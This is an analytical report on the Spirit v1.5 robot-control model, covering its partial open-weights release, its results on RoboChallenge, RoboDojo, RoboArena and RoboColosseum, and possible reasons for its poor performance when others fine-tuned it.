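Anyone can download and run Spirit v1.5, but Spirit AI's January release included a ready-to-use model for only one of the 30 RoboChallenge tasks. To use it on any other task, researchers had to fine-tune it first. RoboDojo, a benchmark from July 2026, fine-tuned the model and reported one success in 180 runs on physical robots.

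### What Spirit AI published

Spirit AI offers four main items in its README: the pre-trained base weights, the code that runs the model, the client that connects it to RoboChallenge's robots, and a checkpoint for the desk task. Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5-for-RoboChallenge-move-objects-into-box* (2026), the checkpoint's page, describes it as a fine-tuned version of the public base model.

| Item | Status in the README in mid-April 2026 |
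|---|---|
| Base weights | available |
| Inference code | available |
| RoboChallenge client | available |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint for the desk task | available |
| Checkpoints for more tasks | promised for the first quarter of 2026 |
| Fine-tuning code and instructions | promised for the first quarter of 2026 |
| Pre-training code | not mentioned |
| Training data | not mentioned |

Spirit AI appears to have missed its end-of-quarter deadline for the fine-tuning code and the extra checkpoints. Two weeks later, the README still listed them as coming. RoboDojo's team had used some form of fine-tuning code by July, but they didn't say in their paper who wrote it.

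The repository contains a licence file, but neither the README nor the two model pages name the licence. A company would need to read that file before selling a product based on the weights, since some licences forbid commercial use.

A robotics laboratory should be able to run the model fairly easily. Spirit AI lists the exact versions of eight software packages, which helps because mismatched versions are a common reason models fail on another computer. The company tested the code on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. A processor with less memory would probably work, since the model's four to five billion weights take up only about 10 GB at two bytes each.

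Few people seem to have tried the desk checkpoint. In one month of 2026, Hugging Face counted nine downloads of it and 75 of the base model.

### Open weights and open source

Spirit AI announced in a press release headline that the model "Goes Open Source", and Xinhua reported that the company had open-sourced the model "and related resources". People in AI use "open source" in both a loose sense and a stricter one.

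Spirit v1.5 is an "open-weights" model, meaning that its developer published the finished weights without the training data and training code. Many companies and journalists would call it open source. However, anyone can read, change and rebuild ordinary open-source software from its source code, while an outsider also needs the training data and training code to rebuild a neural network.

With the open weights, a laboratory can run the model on its own robots, study the network's structure and fine-tune it for new tasks. But it can't repeat the pre-training or check the training recordings for errors. It also can't test Spirit AI's claim about unscripted data, because that would require both the unscripted recordings and the scripted ones the company compared them with.

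Outsiders also cannot find out whether the pre-training data included RoboChallenge's own demonstrations, which had been public for about three months when Spirit v1.5 took first place. Pre-training on them would not have broken any rule that Yakefu and colleagues describe, but it would have given the base model an advantage on Table30 that it wouldn't have elsewhere.

Physical Intelligence didn't publish all of π0.5's training data either, but its openpi code includes fine-tuning tools, so other groups can adapt the model the way its developers intended. Anyone who downloaded Spirit v1.5 in January had to write their own fine-tuning code.

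RoboDojo has stricter publication rules than RoboChallenge. According to Chen and colleagues, a team can test a model privately without releasing anything, but to get a verified place on the leaderboard it must publish the exact checkpoint, the training and deployment code, the settings, and instructions for repeating the result. RoboDojo also tests the model on hidden object layouts and rejects the entry if the success rate there differs significantly from the public one. Entries without the published files go on a separate, unverified list. Spirit AI's January release would have met the checkpoint requirement for one task, but not the training code requirement.

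### Rerunning the published task

Outsiders can use the desk checkpoint to check part of the January result directly. They can request a test of the desk task from RoboChallenge, then give Spirit AI's launch script the job number, their access token and the checkpoint's location. The script waits for the test to begin, then controls the Franka arm for up to ten attempts.

Spirit v1.5 cleared the desk in eight of ten attempts, according to the *DM0* results used earlier. If its true success rate is 80%, a rerun of ten attempts should produce at least six successes about 97% of the time. But the true rate could easily be lower, because the estimate comes from only ten attempts. A fall from eight successes to three could still be chance. If an unchanged model succeeded 11 times across two sets of ten attempts, the successes would be split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. A fall to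 zero or one would be hard to explain by chance.

A successful rerun would confirm that the public checkpoint can do the task, but it would not prove that Spirit AI used the same checkpoint in January, since RoboChallenge can't see which model an entrant is running. This distinction matters little to most users, who care about the model they can download, but it matters more for judging whether the leaderboard entry was honest.

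An outsider could investigate whether the public checkpoint was the model used in the January test by giving it the camera images from that test and comparing its output with the robot's recorded movements. The two would never match exactly, because the action head starts from new random noise each time. But if the checkpoint generated many possible movements for each image and the recorded movement was usually far from all of them, a different model probably produced it. This would require the original images, and compressed website videos might not be good enough.

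The desk task accounts for only ten of the 300 attempts behind the ranking, so even a perfect rerun of it would leave the other 290 unchecked.

### Rebuilding the other 29 entries

An outsider would have to fine-tune the base model for the remaining 29 tasks, but could use RoboChallenge's public demonstrations to do it. Yakefu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning took about a day per task on a machine with eight graphics processors, so 29 tasks would take that machine about a month. RoboChallenge's staff would then have to run 290 attempts.

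The missing fine-tuning code is a bigger problem. Without it, an outsider has to choose how fast the weights should change, how long to train, whether to adjust the backbone and how to scale the movements for each robot. Spirit AI doesn't describe these choices in its README, so two competent teams could choose differently and get quite different success rates.

A poor result would therefore be ambiguous, because either the base model or the new fine-tuning could have caused it. But if an independent team fine-tuned the public weights and scored close to 50%, that would be strong evidence that the base model is as capable as the ranking suggests.

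Spirit AI could have made the check easier and its result clearer by uploading the other 29 of its 30 fine-tuned checkpoints. With all 30, nobody would need to train anything, and a rerun should give a success rate between about 45% and 56%, based on the standard error calculated earlier for the difference between two tests. A change in lighting or camera position could widen that range.

### How RoboDojo tested the model

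Academic researchers run RoboDojo, which has 42 simulated tasks and 18 on physical robots. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models for the simulated tasks and ten of them for the physical ones. They started from the public Spirit v1.5 weights and used their own demonstrations, so the test shows how well the model could perform when another group fine-tunes it.

The simulated robot has two ARX X5 arms. For training, the team provided about 21 hours of data, made up of 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks and 100 recordings of a separate task with varied backgrounds and clutter. The other eight tasks had no demonstrations because they test whether a model can apply known skills to a new instruction. The team trained most models three times from different random starting points and ran each version 50 times per task, for 6,300 attempts per model.

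The physical tests used three two-armed robots: the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations for each of the 18 tasks, about 18 hours in all. The team trained one version of each model per type of robot, so each version had to learn six tasks. Each version then attempted each of its tasks ten times.

Before every attempt, the tester arranged the objects to match a reference image, much as RoboChallenge's staff do. Three people scored each video separately without knowing which model controlled the robot. To see how much the results varied, the team tested three models, not including Spirit v1.5, three times each. The standard deviation of each model's overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points.

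The physical tests differed from Table30 in several ways that could lower a success rate.

| | Table30 | RoboDojo (physical robots) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30 | 18 |
| Robots | four types, with one or two arms | three types, all with two arms |
| Demonstrations per task | up to 1,000 | 100 |
| Separate model for each task | allowed | no |
| Who fine-tuned Spirit v1.5 | Spirit AI | RoboDojo's team |
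| Spirit v1.5 success rate | 50.33% | 0.6% |
| π0.5 success rate | 42.67% | 12.8% |

### The results

On the physical robots, Spirit v1.5 had one success in 180 attempts, compared with 23 for π0.5. With partial credit, it scored 1.6 out of 100, and π0.5 scored 22.9. Only one of the ten models did worse. Human operators steering the same robots completed every attempt, so the equipment could do the tasks.

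| Robot | Attempts per model | Spirit v1.5 successes | Spirit v1.5 score | π0.5 successes | π0.5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX X5 | 60 | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 27.7 |
| Piper | 60 | 1 | 4.0 | 13 | 32.0 |
| Piper X | 60 | 0 | 0.7 | 2 | 9.1 |

Spirit v1.5's one success was at stacking bowls with the Piper. It also earned some points for standing bottles upright and capping a pen, but none on the other 15 tasks. Those included putting objects into a basket, which sounds much like the desk task on Table30.

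Spirit v1.5 did just as poorly in simulation, where it ranked 28th of the 30 models, with a score of 0.23 out of 100 and a success rate of 0.14%.

| Type of simulated task | Tasks | Spirit v1.5 success rate | π0.5 success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (changed objects, lighting and clutter) | 12 | 0.50% | 8.17% |
| Precision | 8 | 0% | 5.50% |
| Long tasks with many steps | 8 | 0% | 14.67% |
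| Memory | 6 | 0.22% | 4.56% |
| New instructions without demonstrations | 8 | 0% | 1.67% |
| Average of the five types | 42 | 0.14% | 6.91% |

These percentages correspond to about 11 successes in 6,300 attempts for Spirit v1.5 and about 450 for π0.5. Spirit v1.5 scored no points in the half of the generalisation tests where the team changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter.

The difference between Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 is far too large to be due to luck. The results were still the same on 4 August, according to the leaderboard in *XPolicyLab* (Chen, Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the software that RoboDojo uses to connect models to its robots.

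### Regrading the videos with an AI judge

In *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, the newer version of the AI grading system described earlier. They used it to grade the videos RoboDojo had released. They didn't train or run any robot models themselves, so their figures are a second assessment of the same attempts.

They counted an attempt as a success if the judge's estimate of progress ever reached 100%. By this measure, Spirit v1.5 succeeded in 0% of attempts on the physical robots and π0.5 in 17.06%. Human graders put the rates at 0.6% and 12.8%.

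The AI judge assessed fewer attempts than the human graders. The published percentages are consistent with 120 videos of Spirit v1.5 and 170 of π0.5, while RoboDojo ran each model 180 times. Spirit v1.5's one success may have been in a missing video, or the judge may have failed to recognise it.

For the simulated tasks, the judge gave Spirit v1.5 a success rate of 1.74%, about 12 times RoboDojo's figure of 0.14%. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues left out the memory tasks and weighted the remaining tasks equally, whereas RoboDojo averages its five types of task. But recalculating RoboDojo's results with Liu and colleagues' method raises the success rate only to 0.17%.

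Most of the remaining difference is probably due to the judge's mistakes. The 1.74% is consistent with five successes in 288 videos. At RoboDojo's rate, a random sample of that size would contain about half a success on average, and fewer than one in 5,000 such samples would contain five or more. Across the 16 models in the simulated comparison, the judge's success rates averaged 1.29 percentage points higher than RoboDojo's. An error of that size hardly matters for a model that succeeds half the time, but it can be larger than the entire success rate of a model that almost never succeeds. The 1.74% is therefore no reason to think Spirit v1.5 did better than RoboDojo reported.

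The human graders had given Spirit v1.5 almost no points, but the judge estimated that it got at least a quarter of the way through the task in 67% of the physical attempts, the third-highest share of the nine models compared. By the same estimates, it got halfway in 29% and three quarters of the way in 7.5%.

Both results could be right, because RoboDojo's graders award points for completed steps, while the AI judge can also credit a gripper for moving towards an object. Spirit v1.5 may often have reached for the right object without picking it up. However, the 60 missing videos may make the model look better than it was. Sixty is also the number of attempts on one type of robot. If the missing videos were from the ARX X5, the AI judge assessed no attempts on the robot with which Spirit v1.5 earned no points.

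Liu and colleagues also measured recovery. For each attempt in which the robot lost ground, they calculated how much of its largest setback it later made up. The typical figure was 51% for Spirit v1.5, the lowest of the nine models, and 100% for π0.5. Spirit AI had argued that unscripted recordings teach a model to recover from mistakes. The result is only mild evidence against that claim, because in a test on 700 robot recordings, the judge recognised just half of the moments when a robot was moving away from its goal. RoboDojo's reviewers had also removed demonstrations in which the operator hesitated too much, so the fine-tuning may have weakened any recovery skills from pre-training.

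### Harder tasks and fewer demonstrations

RoboDojo's tasks are harder for current models than those in Table30. In one, the robot must put a steak and a knife on a cutting board, put vegetables and shrimp into a pot, move it to a stove and cover it. In another, the robot must cover three coloured blocks, remember where each one is and uncover them in a given order.

The results for π0.5 allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Its success rate on RoboDojo's physical robots was 30% of its rate on Table30. If Spirit v1.5 had declined in the same proportion, it would have succeeded in about 15% of its 180 attempts, or 27. The older π0 declined much more steeply, from 28.33% on Table30 to 1.7% on RoboDojo. With a proportional decline that steep, Spirit v1.5 would have had about five successes instead of one.

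The same pattern appears in a single task, stacking bowls. On Table30, Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 each succeeded in all ten attempts. On RoboDojo's version, π0.5 succeeded six times and Spirit v1.5 once. The bowls, robots and layouts weren't identical, but RoboDojo's version was evidently manageable for π0.5, which had done no better than Spirit v1.5 on Table30.

Having less training data probably also hurt Spirit v1.5 on RoboDojo. For Table30, Spirit AI could train a separate copy of the model for each task, using up to 1,000 demonstrations. On RoboDojo, one copy had to learn six tasks from 100 demonstrations each. When π0.5 was trained on many Table30 tasks together, with about 50 demonstrations of each, it succeeded less than half as often as the copies trained separately for each task. Spirit v1.5 may depend even more than π0.5 on having many demonstrations. If so, it would be a poor choice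 for laboratories that can't record hundreds of them for each new task.

A change of robot doesn't fully explain the result either. Spirit v1.5 succeeded in 52 of 110 attempts with Table30's single ARX-5 arm, but earned no points in 60 attempts with RoboDojo's pair of ARX X5 arms. Controlling two arms is harder, but Spirit v1.5 succeeded in 50 of 110 attempts with the two-armed Aloha.

### A fault in the fine-tuning or the connection

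A model can fail because of a mistake in the code around it. RoboDojo connects each model through an adapter, a short program that converts the robot's images and joint positions into the form the model expects, and the model's output back into commands. *XPolicyLab* lists details that can change unnoticed when engineers write such code, such as the camera names, the order of the colours in an image and the scale of the gripper's position.

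If a model learned that 0 means a closed gripper and 1 an open one, but the adapter used the opposite convention, the arm would reach for the mug correctly and then open its gripper when it should close. Nothing would crash, so the model would just seem bad at grasping.

RoboDojo's software checks new adapters by examining the files, running the model on artificial inputs and confirming that the output has the right structure. These checks would catch a missing number or a program that doesn't start, but they may not catch a reversed gripper, because a wrong command can have the same structure as a right one.

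Spirit AI staff seem to have worked on this adapter, which makes an elementary mistake less likely. *XPolicyLab* credits the Spirit v1.5 adapter to Junliang Guo, Tong Zhang and Yixing Chen. Guo shares his name with Spirit AI's head of pre-training, and the README lists a guojunliang address at the company as one of two contacts. Chen and colleagues also thank all three for providing their model and supporting its integration and evaluation.

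The RoboDojo paper, however, describes the fine-tuning as its own team's work, and it isn't clear how closely Spirit AI's staff supervised it. Chen and colleagues report only the starting checkpoint, the number of training steps and the batch size (the number of examples the network processes in each step). They don't give the length of the action chunks or say whether they adjusted the backbone, and either choice could affect the result.

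Too little training is an unlikely cause. For the simulated tasks, Spirit v1.5 trained for 50,000 steps of 256 examples each, or 12.8 million examples. π0.5 trained on 15.4 million, only a fifth more. For the physical robots, both models trained for the same number of steps with the same number of examples per step.

The best evidence of a fault comes from StarVLA-α, the model mentioned earlier that shares Spirit v1.5's backbone but had no robot pre-training.

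| | Spirit v1.5 | StarVLA-α |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct |
| Robot pre-training | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning examples, simulation | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| Success rate, simulation | 0.14% | 3.24% |
| Successes on physical robots | 1 of 180 | 3 of 180 |

The gap on the physical robots is too small to mean much, but the gap in simulation is clear. Spirit v1.5 succeeded far less often, despite having the same backbone, the same number of fine-tuning examples and a large amount of extra robot training. Even ACT, a small model that RoboDojo's team trained from scratch for each task, had a higher success rate in simulation, at 0.32%. Pre-training on thousands of hours of robot work should help with new tasks, or at worst make little difference. Here it seems to have made the model more than 20 times worse, so a mistake somewhere in the process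 is a serious possibility.

The AI judge's results partly fit that explanation. A model that often reaches for the right object but hardly ever finishes a step could have a small error in its gripper commands or in how it scales its movements. But the gripper must have worked in at least one attempt on the Piper, since the robot stacked the bowls, so any fault would have to be subtle or limited to some of the robots.

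### A base model that adapts poorly

The other main possibility is that Spirit v1.5's weights are a poor starting point for new robots. Wang and colleagues warned that training on movements can erase some of what a vision-language model had learned about pictures and language. If Spirit AI's pre-training did this, or tied the network closely to the company's own robots and recording devices, RoboDojo's small set of demonstrations may not have been enough to correct it. StarVLA-α, whose backbone had not been through such pre-training, would then have had a better starting point.

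This seems to conflict with Spirit AI's January experiment, in which unscripted pre-training helped models learn new tasks faster. But the company compared only its own models, so all of them could have adapted worse than π0.5.

Dexmal's model, DM0, showed a similar drop. It succeeded in 62% of its Table30 attempts, but on RoboDojo it failed all 180 physical attempts and succeeded in 0.05% of the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues write that it often sent unstable commands, which made the robot move so erratically that staff had to watch it closely or step in.

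Spirit v1.5 and DM0 both did well on Table30 when their own developers fine-tuned them, but very badly when RoboDojo's team did. RoboChallenge's staff and RoboDojo's team each fine-tuned π0.5 without its developer and got good results compared with other models. This may be because Spirit v1.5 and DM0 need special treatment that only their developers know, or because their developers tuned them so closely to Table30 that little carried over. Either explanation would give a laboratory choosing a model to download a reason to prefer π0.5.

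Neither Chen et al. nor Liu et al. report a response from Spirit AI to the low scores. RoboDojo publishes its videos and lets entrants appeal scoring errors, but an appeal would not help if the problem was in the fine-tuning or the adapter.

The evidence suggests that harder tasks and fewer demonstrations account for a large part of the decline, but probably not all of it. A fault in the fine-tuning or the adapter, or damage to the backbone during Spirit AI's own training, would explain why Spirit v1.5 did worse than a model without any robot pre-training. The published results aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

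One way to do so would be to train the base model on RoboChallenge's desk demonstrations with RoboDojo's fine-tuning code, then test both the result and Spirit AI's own desk checkpoint on the Franka arm. If only Spirit AI's version could clear the desk, RoboDojo's fine-tuning would be the likely cause. If both did equally well, the adapter, the small number of demonstrations or the base model itself would be more likely.

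## Was Spirit v1.5 better than its rivals, and who has led since?

Spirit v1.5 had the best reported result on Table30 in January 2026, but it held first place for a month at most. By 10 February, two other Chinese models had passed it, one narrowly and the other by a wide margin. Spirit AI's next model, v1.6, led a different benchmark in June until the organisers removed it. π0.5, the model that Spirit v1.5 had overtaken, still came first in some comparisons in November.

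### The January leaderboard

These are the reported Table30 results for models entered by mid-January.

| Model | Type of entry | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit v1.5 | specialist | 50.33% |
| π0.5 | specialist | 42.67% |
| Wall-OSS | not reported | 35.33% |
| π0 | specialist | 28.33% |
| π0.5 | generalist | 17.67% |
| CogACT | specialist | 11.67% |
| π0 | generalist | 9.00% |

Physical Intelligence did not prepare any of the four entries that used its models. RoboChallenge's team fine-tuned the leading π0.5 entry as a baseline for the new benchmark. Spirit AI fine-tuned its own model to win, so it had more reason to keep working on each task until the robot got it right.

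Dexmal's later entry, DM0, shows how much that work can matter. For two tasks, pressing three buttons and watering a plant, Dexmal's researchers added "progress supervision", extra training related to how far along the task is. The specialist copies of DM0 then succeeded nine times out of ten on the buttons and eight out of ten on the plant. *DM0* describes this extra training only for the specialists, and the generalist version failed both tasks every time. Training on many tasks together may have caused some of that gap. But Spirit v1.5's biggest win over π0.5, nine successes to none, was on the same three-button task, and a similar difference in preparation could explain it.

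Some strong models were also missing from the reported Table30 entries. Physical Intelligence had presented π*0.6, a successor to π0.5 that learned from its own attempts at a task as well as from demonstrations, in November 2025, but kept the weights private. Google DeepMind had announced Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025 and offered its robot-control model only to selected partners. RoboChallenge lets entrants keep their models private, so its rules don't explain why these two were absent. Nobody can say how either would have scored, because their developers tested them on other tasks and robots.

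A Chinese model therefore beat the best open model from a leading US company on Table30, by a margin that was probably not due to luck. The result doesn't support the claim that Chinese robot models had overtaken American ones, because the US company hadn't entered, its newest model wasn't tested, and a Chinese competitor's staff had prepared the model that lost.

### Who took first place next

The table follows the highest reported success rate on Table30. The first four entries are specialists.

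| Date | Leader | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| late 2025 | π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 42.67% |
| 11 January 2026 | Spirit v1.5 | Spirit AI | 50.33% |
| by early February 2026 | GigaBrain-0.1 | GigaAI and the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | 51.67% |
| by 10 February 2026 | DM0 | Dexmal and StepFun | 62.00% |
| by 16 November 2026 | not named | not named | nearly 70% |

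GigaBrain-0.1 and Spirit v1.5 were effectively tied. In the same set of results, GigaBrain-0.1 succeeded in 155 of 300 attempts and Spirit v1.5 in 153, a difference of about a quarter of its standard error. They were good at different tasks, though. GigaBrain-0.1 arranged the paper cups eight times and watered the plant six times, while Spirit v1.5 never succeeded at either. Spirit v1.5 was far better at pressing the buttons and putting shoes on the rack.

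GigaBrain-0.1 soon lost first place. On 12 February, Optics Valley, a technology zone in Wuhan, announced on its website that the model ranked second in the world (*OVC's robot brain ranks second globally on RoboChallenge platform*, 2026). This is consistent with the results in *DM0*, where Dexmal's model was already ahead.

DM0's lead was much larger. It had 186 successes, 33 more than Spirit v1.5, and was ahead on all four types of robot. Its lead of 11 percentage points is more than four times the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.6 points by the task-by-task method used earlier, so chance in individual attempts can't explain it. Some of the gap came from tasks that Spirit v1.5 had never completed, such as plugging in the network cable, which DM0 did eight times.

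Higher image resolution may have helped DM0 with the cable. It takes images of 728 by 728 pixels, about ten times as many pixels as the 224-by-224 images that Yakefu and colleagues blamed for the first models' trouble with exact positioning. DM0 has about two billion weights, half as many as Spirit v1.5's backbone alone, so size doesn't explain the result. Its developers also trained it differently, mixing robot recordings and driving scenes into the vision-language model's training from an early stage. When they later added the action head, they stopped its errors from changing the backbone, to preserve the backbone's earlier training.

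Little is recorded about the rankings after February. Zhidongxi's *榜单之外* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 16 November, says that first place on Table30 changed hands several times in the benchmark's first year and that the best success rate rose from a little over 40% to nearly 70%, but it doesn't name the leader. The 40% figure matches π0.5's specialist result, so the 70% figure is probably for a specialist too. If so, Spirit v1.5's January result is almost 20 percentage points lower.

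Progress on these 30 tasks may also matter less in future. The Qwen team calls the benchmark "Table30 v1", which implies a second version, and RoboChallenge used 30 new tasks for its CVPR contest. A model that leads on the old tasks would still need to do well on the new ones.

### The organiser's own model

DM0, which Dexmal developed with StepFun, a Chinese developer of large language models, took first place on RoboChallenge, Dexmal's own benchmark. The experiments section of *DM0* presents RoboChallenge as a real-world benchmark but does not mention that Dexmal runs it.

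This conflict of interest could affect the results. RoboChallenge's staff lay out the objects and mark each stage, so they could unintentionally favour DM0 if they knew which model was running. Their colleagues may also know the hidden starting scenes and the graders' habits better than any outsider, and may find it easier to get practice time. Dexmal trained DM0 partly on its own recordings from Franka, UR5, ARX-5 and Aloha robots, the same four types that Table30 uses. Any company can buy those robots and do the same, but Spirit AI had built its data collection around other equipment.

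None of this is evidence that Dexmal cheated. The company published every checkpoint it had evaluated, both specialist and generalist, and the code to run them, so an outsider with a UR5 arm can test whether its model stacks the coloured blocks. Spirit AI had published one of its 30 checkpoints. The AI judge that regraded the public videos also ranked DM0 near the top, which makes biased grading less likely, although it couldn't detect favourable object positions or extra practice.

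DM0 failed completely on RoboDojo's physical robots, which is a reason for caution, but Spirit v1.5 did almost as badly, so the failure isn't evidence that RoboChallenge favored DM0. Dexmal could remove most of the doubt by using the blind protocol that its researchers proposed.

Dexmal released the model's successor, DM0.5, with its weights in July, according to Leiphone's *对话原力灵机范浩强* (2026), which is based on a conversation with the company's co-founder Fan Haoqiang. DM0.5 stores key images from earlier in a task, which gives it a memory lasting minutes. This should help with Table30's hardest kind of task, where the same picture can occur at different stages, but Leiphone gives no Table30 result for DM0.5.

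### The generalist ranking

Success rates are much lower in the generalist ranking than among the specialists.

| Entry | Date | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, prepared by volunteers | late 2025 | 17.67% | 31.27 |
| DM0 | February 2026 | 37.3% | 49.08 |
| StarVLA-α | April 2026 | "20%" better than π0.5 | not stated |
| Qwen-RobotManip | June 2026 | 45% | 59.83 |

DM0 lost 74 of its 186 successes when one model had to handle all the tasks on a robot. The largest drop was on the two-armed Aloha, from 56 successes to 22, while the single-armed ARX-5 dropped only from 68 to 50. Both robots have 11 tasks, so the number of tasks per model can't account for the difference. Controlling two arms probably leaves less room for error.

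DM0 still had more than twice as many successes as the π0.5 generalist, but the comparison is uneven. The volunteers trained π0.5 on about 50 demonstrations per task, while Dexmal pooled the data from all the tasks on each robot and trained DM0 for 200,000 steps on 16 graphics processors.

In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) investigated how simple a robot model can be. They took the Qwen3-VL backbone and added a small network that outputs a chunk of movements in a single pass, without diffusion or flow matching. The model had no robot pre-training and received neither joint positions nor earlier images. They report that a single generalist model beat π0.5 by 20% on RoboChallenge. Its success rate was about 38%, roughly level with DM0, if they meant 20 percentage points above the π0.5 generalist, or about 21% if they meant a fifth more successes.

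Simulated tests by Ye and colleagues help explain why so many different designs can do well on a leaderboard. With the same backbone and training data, the simple network succeeded in 53.8% of attempts at a set of humanoid tasks, and two flow-matching heads succeeded in 52.8% and 48.9%. Only the version that produced movements as discrete tokens, one after another, was clearly worse across the tests, with 45.0% on the humanoid tasks. They also found that pre-training on a mixture of robot data could make a model worse at controlling different robots, and that data closely matched to the target helped only in some settings.

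This is awkward for Spirit AI, which credits its success to its pre-training data. If a model with no robot pre-training can compete after fine-tuning, a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of good pre-training. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* makes the same criticism of standard benchmarks, arguing that a model can do well by memorising patterns when the test closely resembles the fine-tuning data. Table30 has this weakness, since entrants train on the tasks they will face. On RoboDojo, where demonstrations were scarcer, StarVLA-α did worse than π0.5.

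Qwen-RobotManip nevertheless took first place in the generalist ranking with a great deal of pre-training, on about 38,100 hours of data from public sources. Roughly two thirds of the data was synthetic. To make it, the developers took 1,933 hours of first-person video and replaced the hands with robot arms that followed the same path, repeating this for 15 types of robot. The total therefore includes many versions of the same human actions, so comparing it with the 200,000 hours Spirit AI announced in February would mean little.

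The Qwen team put most of its effort into making recordings from different robots compatible. For example, it describes each movement relative to the camera, so that two arms making the same visible motion produce similar numbers even if their joints differ. The model also uses the robot's actions so far in the current attempt to adjust to that robot.

The Qwen-RobotManip abstract says that the model "ranks 1st in RoboChallenge", but the introduction specifies the generalist track. Its 45% success rate was 17 percentage points below that of DM0's specialists, but it is still impressive beside the January results. With four models instead of 30, Qwen-RobotManip slightly exceeded the success rate of the π0.5 specialists that had led Table30 until Spirit v1.5 arrived, and it came within about five points of Spirit v1.5.

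### How RoboArena ranks models

RoboArena compares models without fine-tuning them for the task. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set it up at seven universities with the same equipment, a Franka arm on a movable table with a standard gripper and cameras. This setup is called DROID, after a public dataset recorded with it.

An evaluator requests two models from the central server, which picks them at random and hides their names. The evaluator arranges any scene they like and writes an instruction, such as putting a cup on a plate. After the first model tries the task, the evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible for the second. The evaluator then gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why.

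Evaluators can use different kitchens because each result only compares two models in the same place. This avoids the problem of separate tests on Table30.

To turn these choices into a ranking, statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor an ability, here *a* and *b*, and estimates the chance that the first one wins:

*p* = σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

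With equal abilities, the chance is 50%. If *a* is larger by 1, it rises to 73%. But this version assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, and a very hard task tells us little because both robots will probably fail. Atreya and colleagues therefore added the task's difficulty, *τ*. In simplified form, the chance that the first model does better is

*p* = σ(*a* − *τ*) × (1 − σ(*b* − *τ*)),

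which is the chance that the first model succeeds multiplied by the chance that the second fails. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. On a task with difficulty 0, the first model does better 37% of the time and the second 13%, so half of the comparisons separate them. With difficulty 4, the figures are about 5% and 2%, and the other 94% of comparisons give no useful information. The full method also allows a model to be unusually good at certain kinds of task. It estimates all of these values from the evaluators' preferences alone.

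To check the method, Atreya and colleagues ran all seven of their models on all 612 tasks that evaluators had chosen, for a total of 4,284 attempts. RoboArena's ranking was closer to this full result than the ranking from a conventional test with fixed tasks at one site was.

RoboArena has its own conflicts of interest. Nvidia researchers helped create it, as did Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, who are co-founders of Physical Intelligence. Blind testing limits how much this can matter, but evaluators receive the internet address of each model's server and could identify a model if they recognised its address.

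### Spirit v1.6's first place and removal

On 3 June 2026, Spirit AI announced that Spirit v1.6 was the first Chinese model to lead RoboArena. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported a rating of 1,924 for v1.6, ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (1,881) and DreamZero (1,763). Nvidia had launched the Cosmos 3 family two days earlier, and The Next Web emphasized the timing in *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*.

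These ratings measure how models compare with one another, so a model could lead while failing most of its tasks. If RoboArena uses the same scale as chess ratings, a 43-point lead means Spirit v1.6 would be preferred to Nvidia's model in about 56% of comparisons. From head-to-head results alone, it would take roughly 260 comparisons to distinguish that from an even match with reasonable confidence. Its 161-point lead over DreamZero corresponds to about 72% and would be much easier to confirm. Neither Feng nor The Next Web gives a margin of error or the number of comparisons.

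RoboArena's organisers later removed the entry over signs of manipulation. The removal doesn't establish who was responsible for any manipulation or how strong the model really is. On the June figures, the removal put Cosmos3-Nano-Policy back in first place, though models entered since then may have passed it.

Even a valid first place would have measured something different from Spirit v1.5's result on Table30.

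| | Table30 | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the test tasks | up to 1,000 demonstrations each | none |
| Who chooses the tasks | RoboChallenge, in advance | each evaluator, on the day |
| Robots | four types at one site | one type at several universities |
| Comparison | separate tests | two models in turn, without names |
| Result | success rate and score | rating relative to other models |

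RoboArena comes closer than Table30 to testing whether a robot can follow a new instruction in a new room. But it covers only one type of arm, and only two of Table30's 30 tasks use that arm. A model's first place on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how it would rank on the other.

Neither news report mentions a public release of Spirit v1.6, the model whose ranking was in dispute, so outsiders apparently could not test it. Spirit AI described both v1.5 and v1.8 as open-source, so outsiders could test those models.

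### How current models compare

RoboColosseum, whose first results date from September and October 2026, combines the two approaches. In its Open Track, evaluators compare two unnamed models on new tasks, as in RoboArena. In its Fine-tune Track, the team gives every model the same 100 demonstrations for each task and trains it with its developer's official recipe until it stops improving. This removes two of the main problems with the January comparison, because no model gets more data or a less suitable recipe than its rivals.

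The best model depended on the robot. After fine-tuning, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 led on the small SO-101 arm, while π0.5 led on the Franka and on a two-armed robot called Bimanual-YAM. π0.5 was by then more than a year old, and Spirit AI had announced ten months earlier that it had surpassed the model. π0.5's results here and on RoboDojo suggest that it adapts well when demonstrations are scarce, which Table30's specialist ranking hardly tests.

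Nguyen and colleagues also found that model rankings differed substantially between the Open Track and the Fine-tune Track on all three robots that appeared in both. Fine-tuned results are therefore more relevant to a laboratory that plans to record demonstrations for its own tasks, while blind tests on new tasks are more relevant to one that wants a robot to work immediately.

The Open Track included five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents built on the kind of large language model that powers chatbots. In 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, the agents performed about as well as the specialised VLAs. No system completed these open-ended tasks reliably. Companies separated by a few points on a robot leaderboard may therefore face their strongest competition from general-purpose AI developers.

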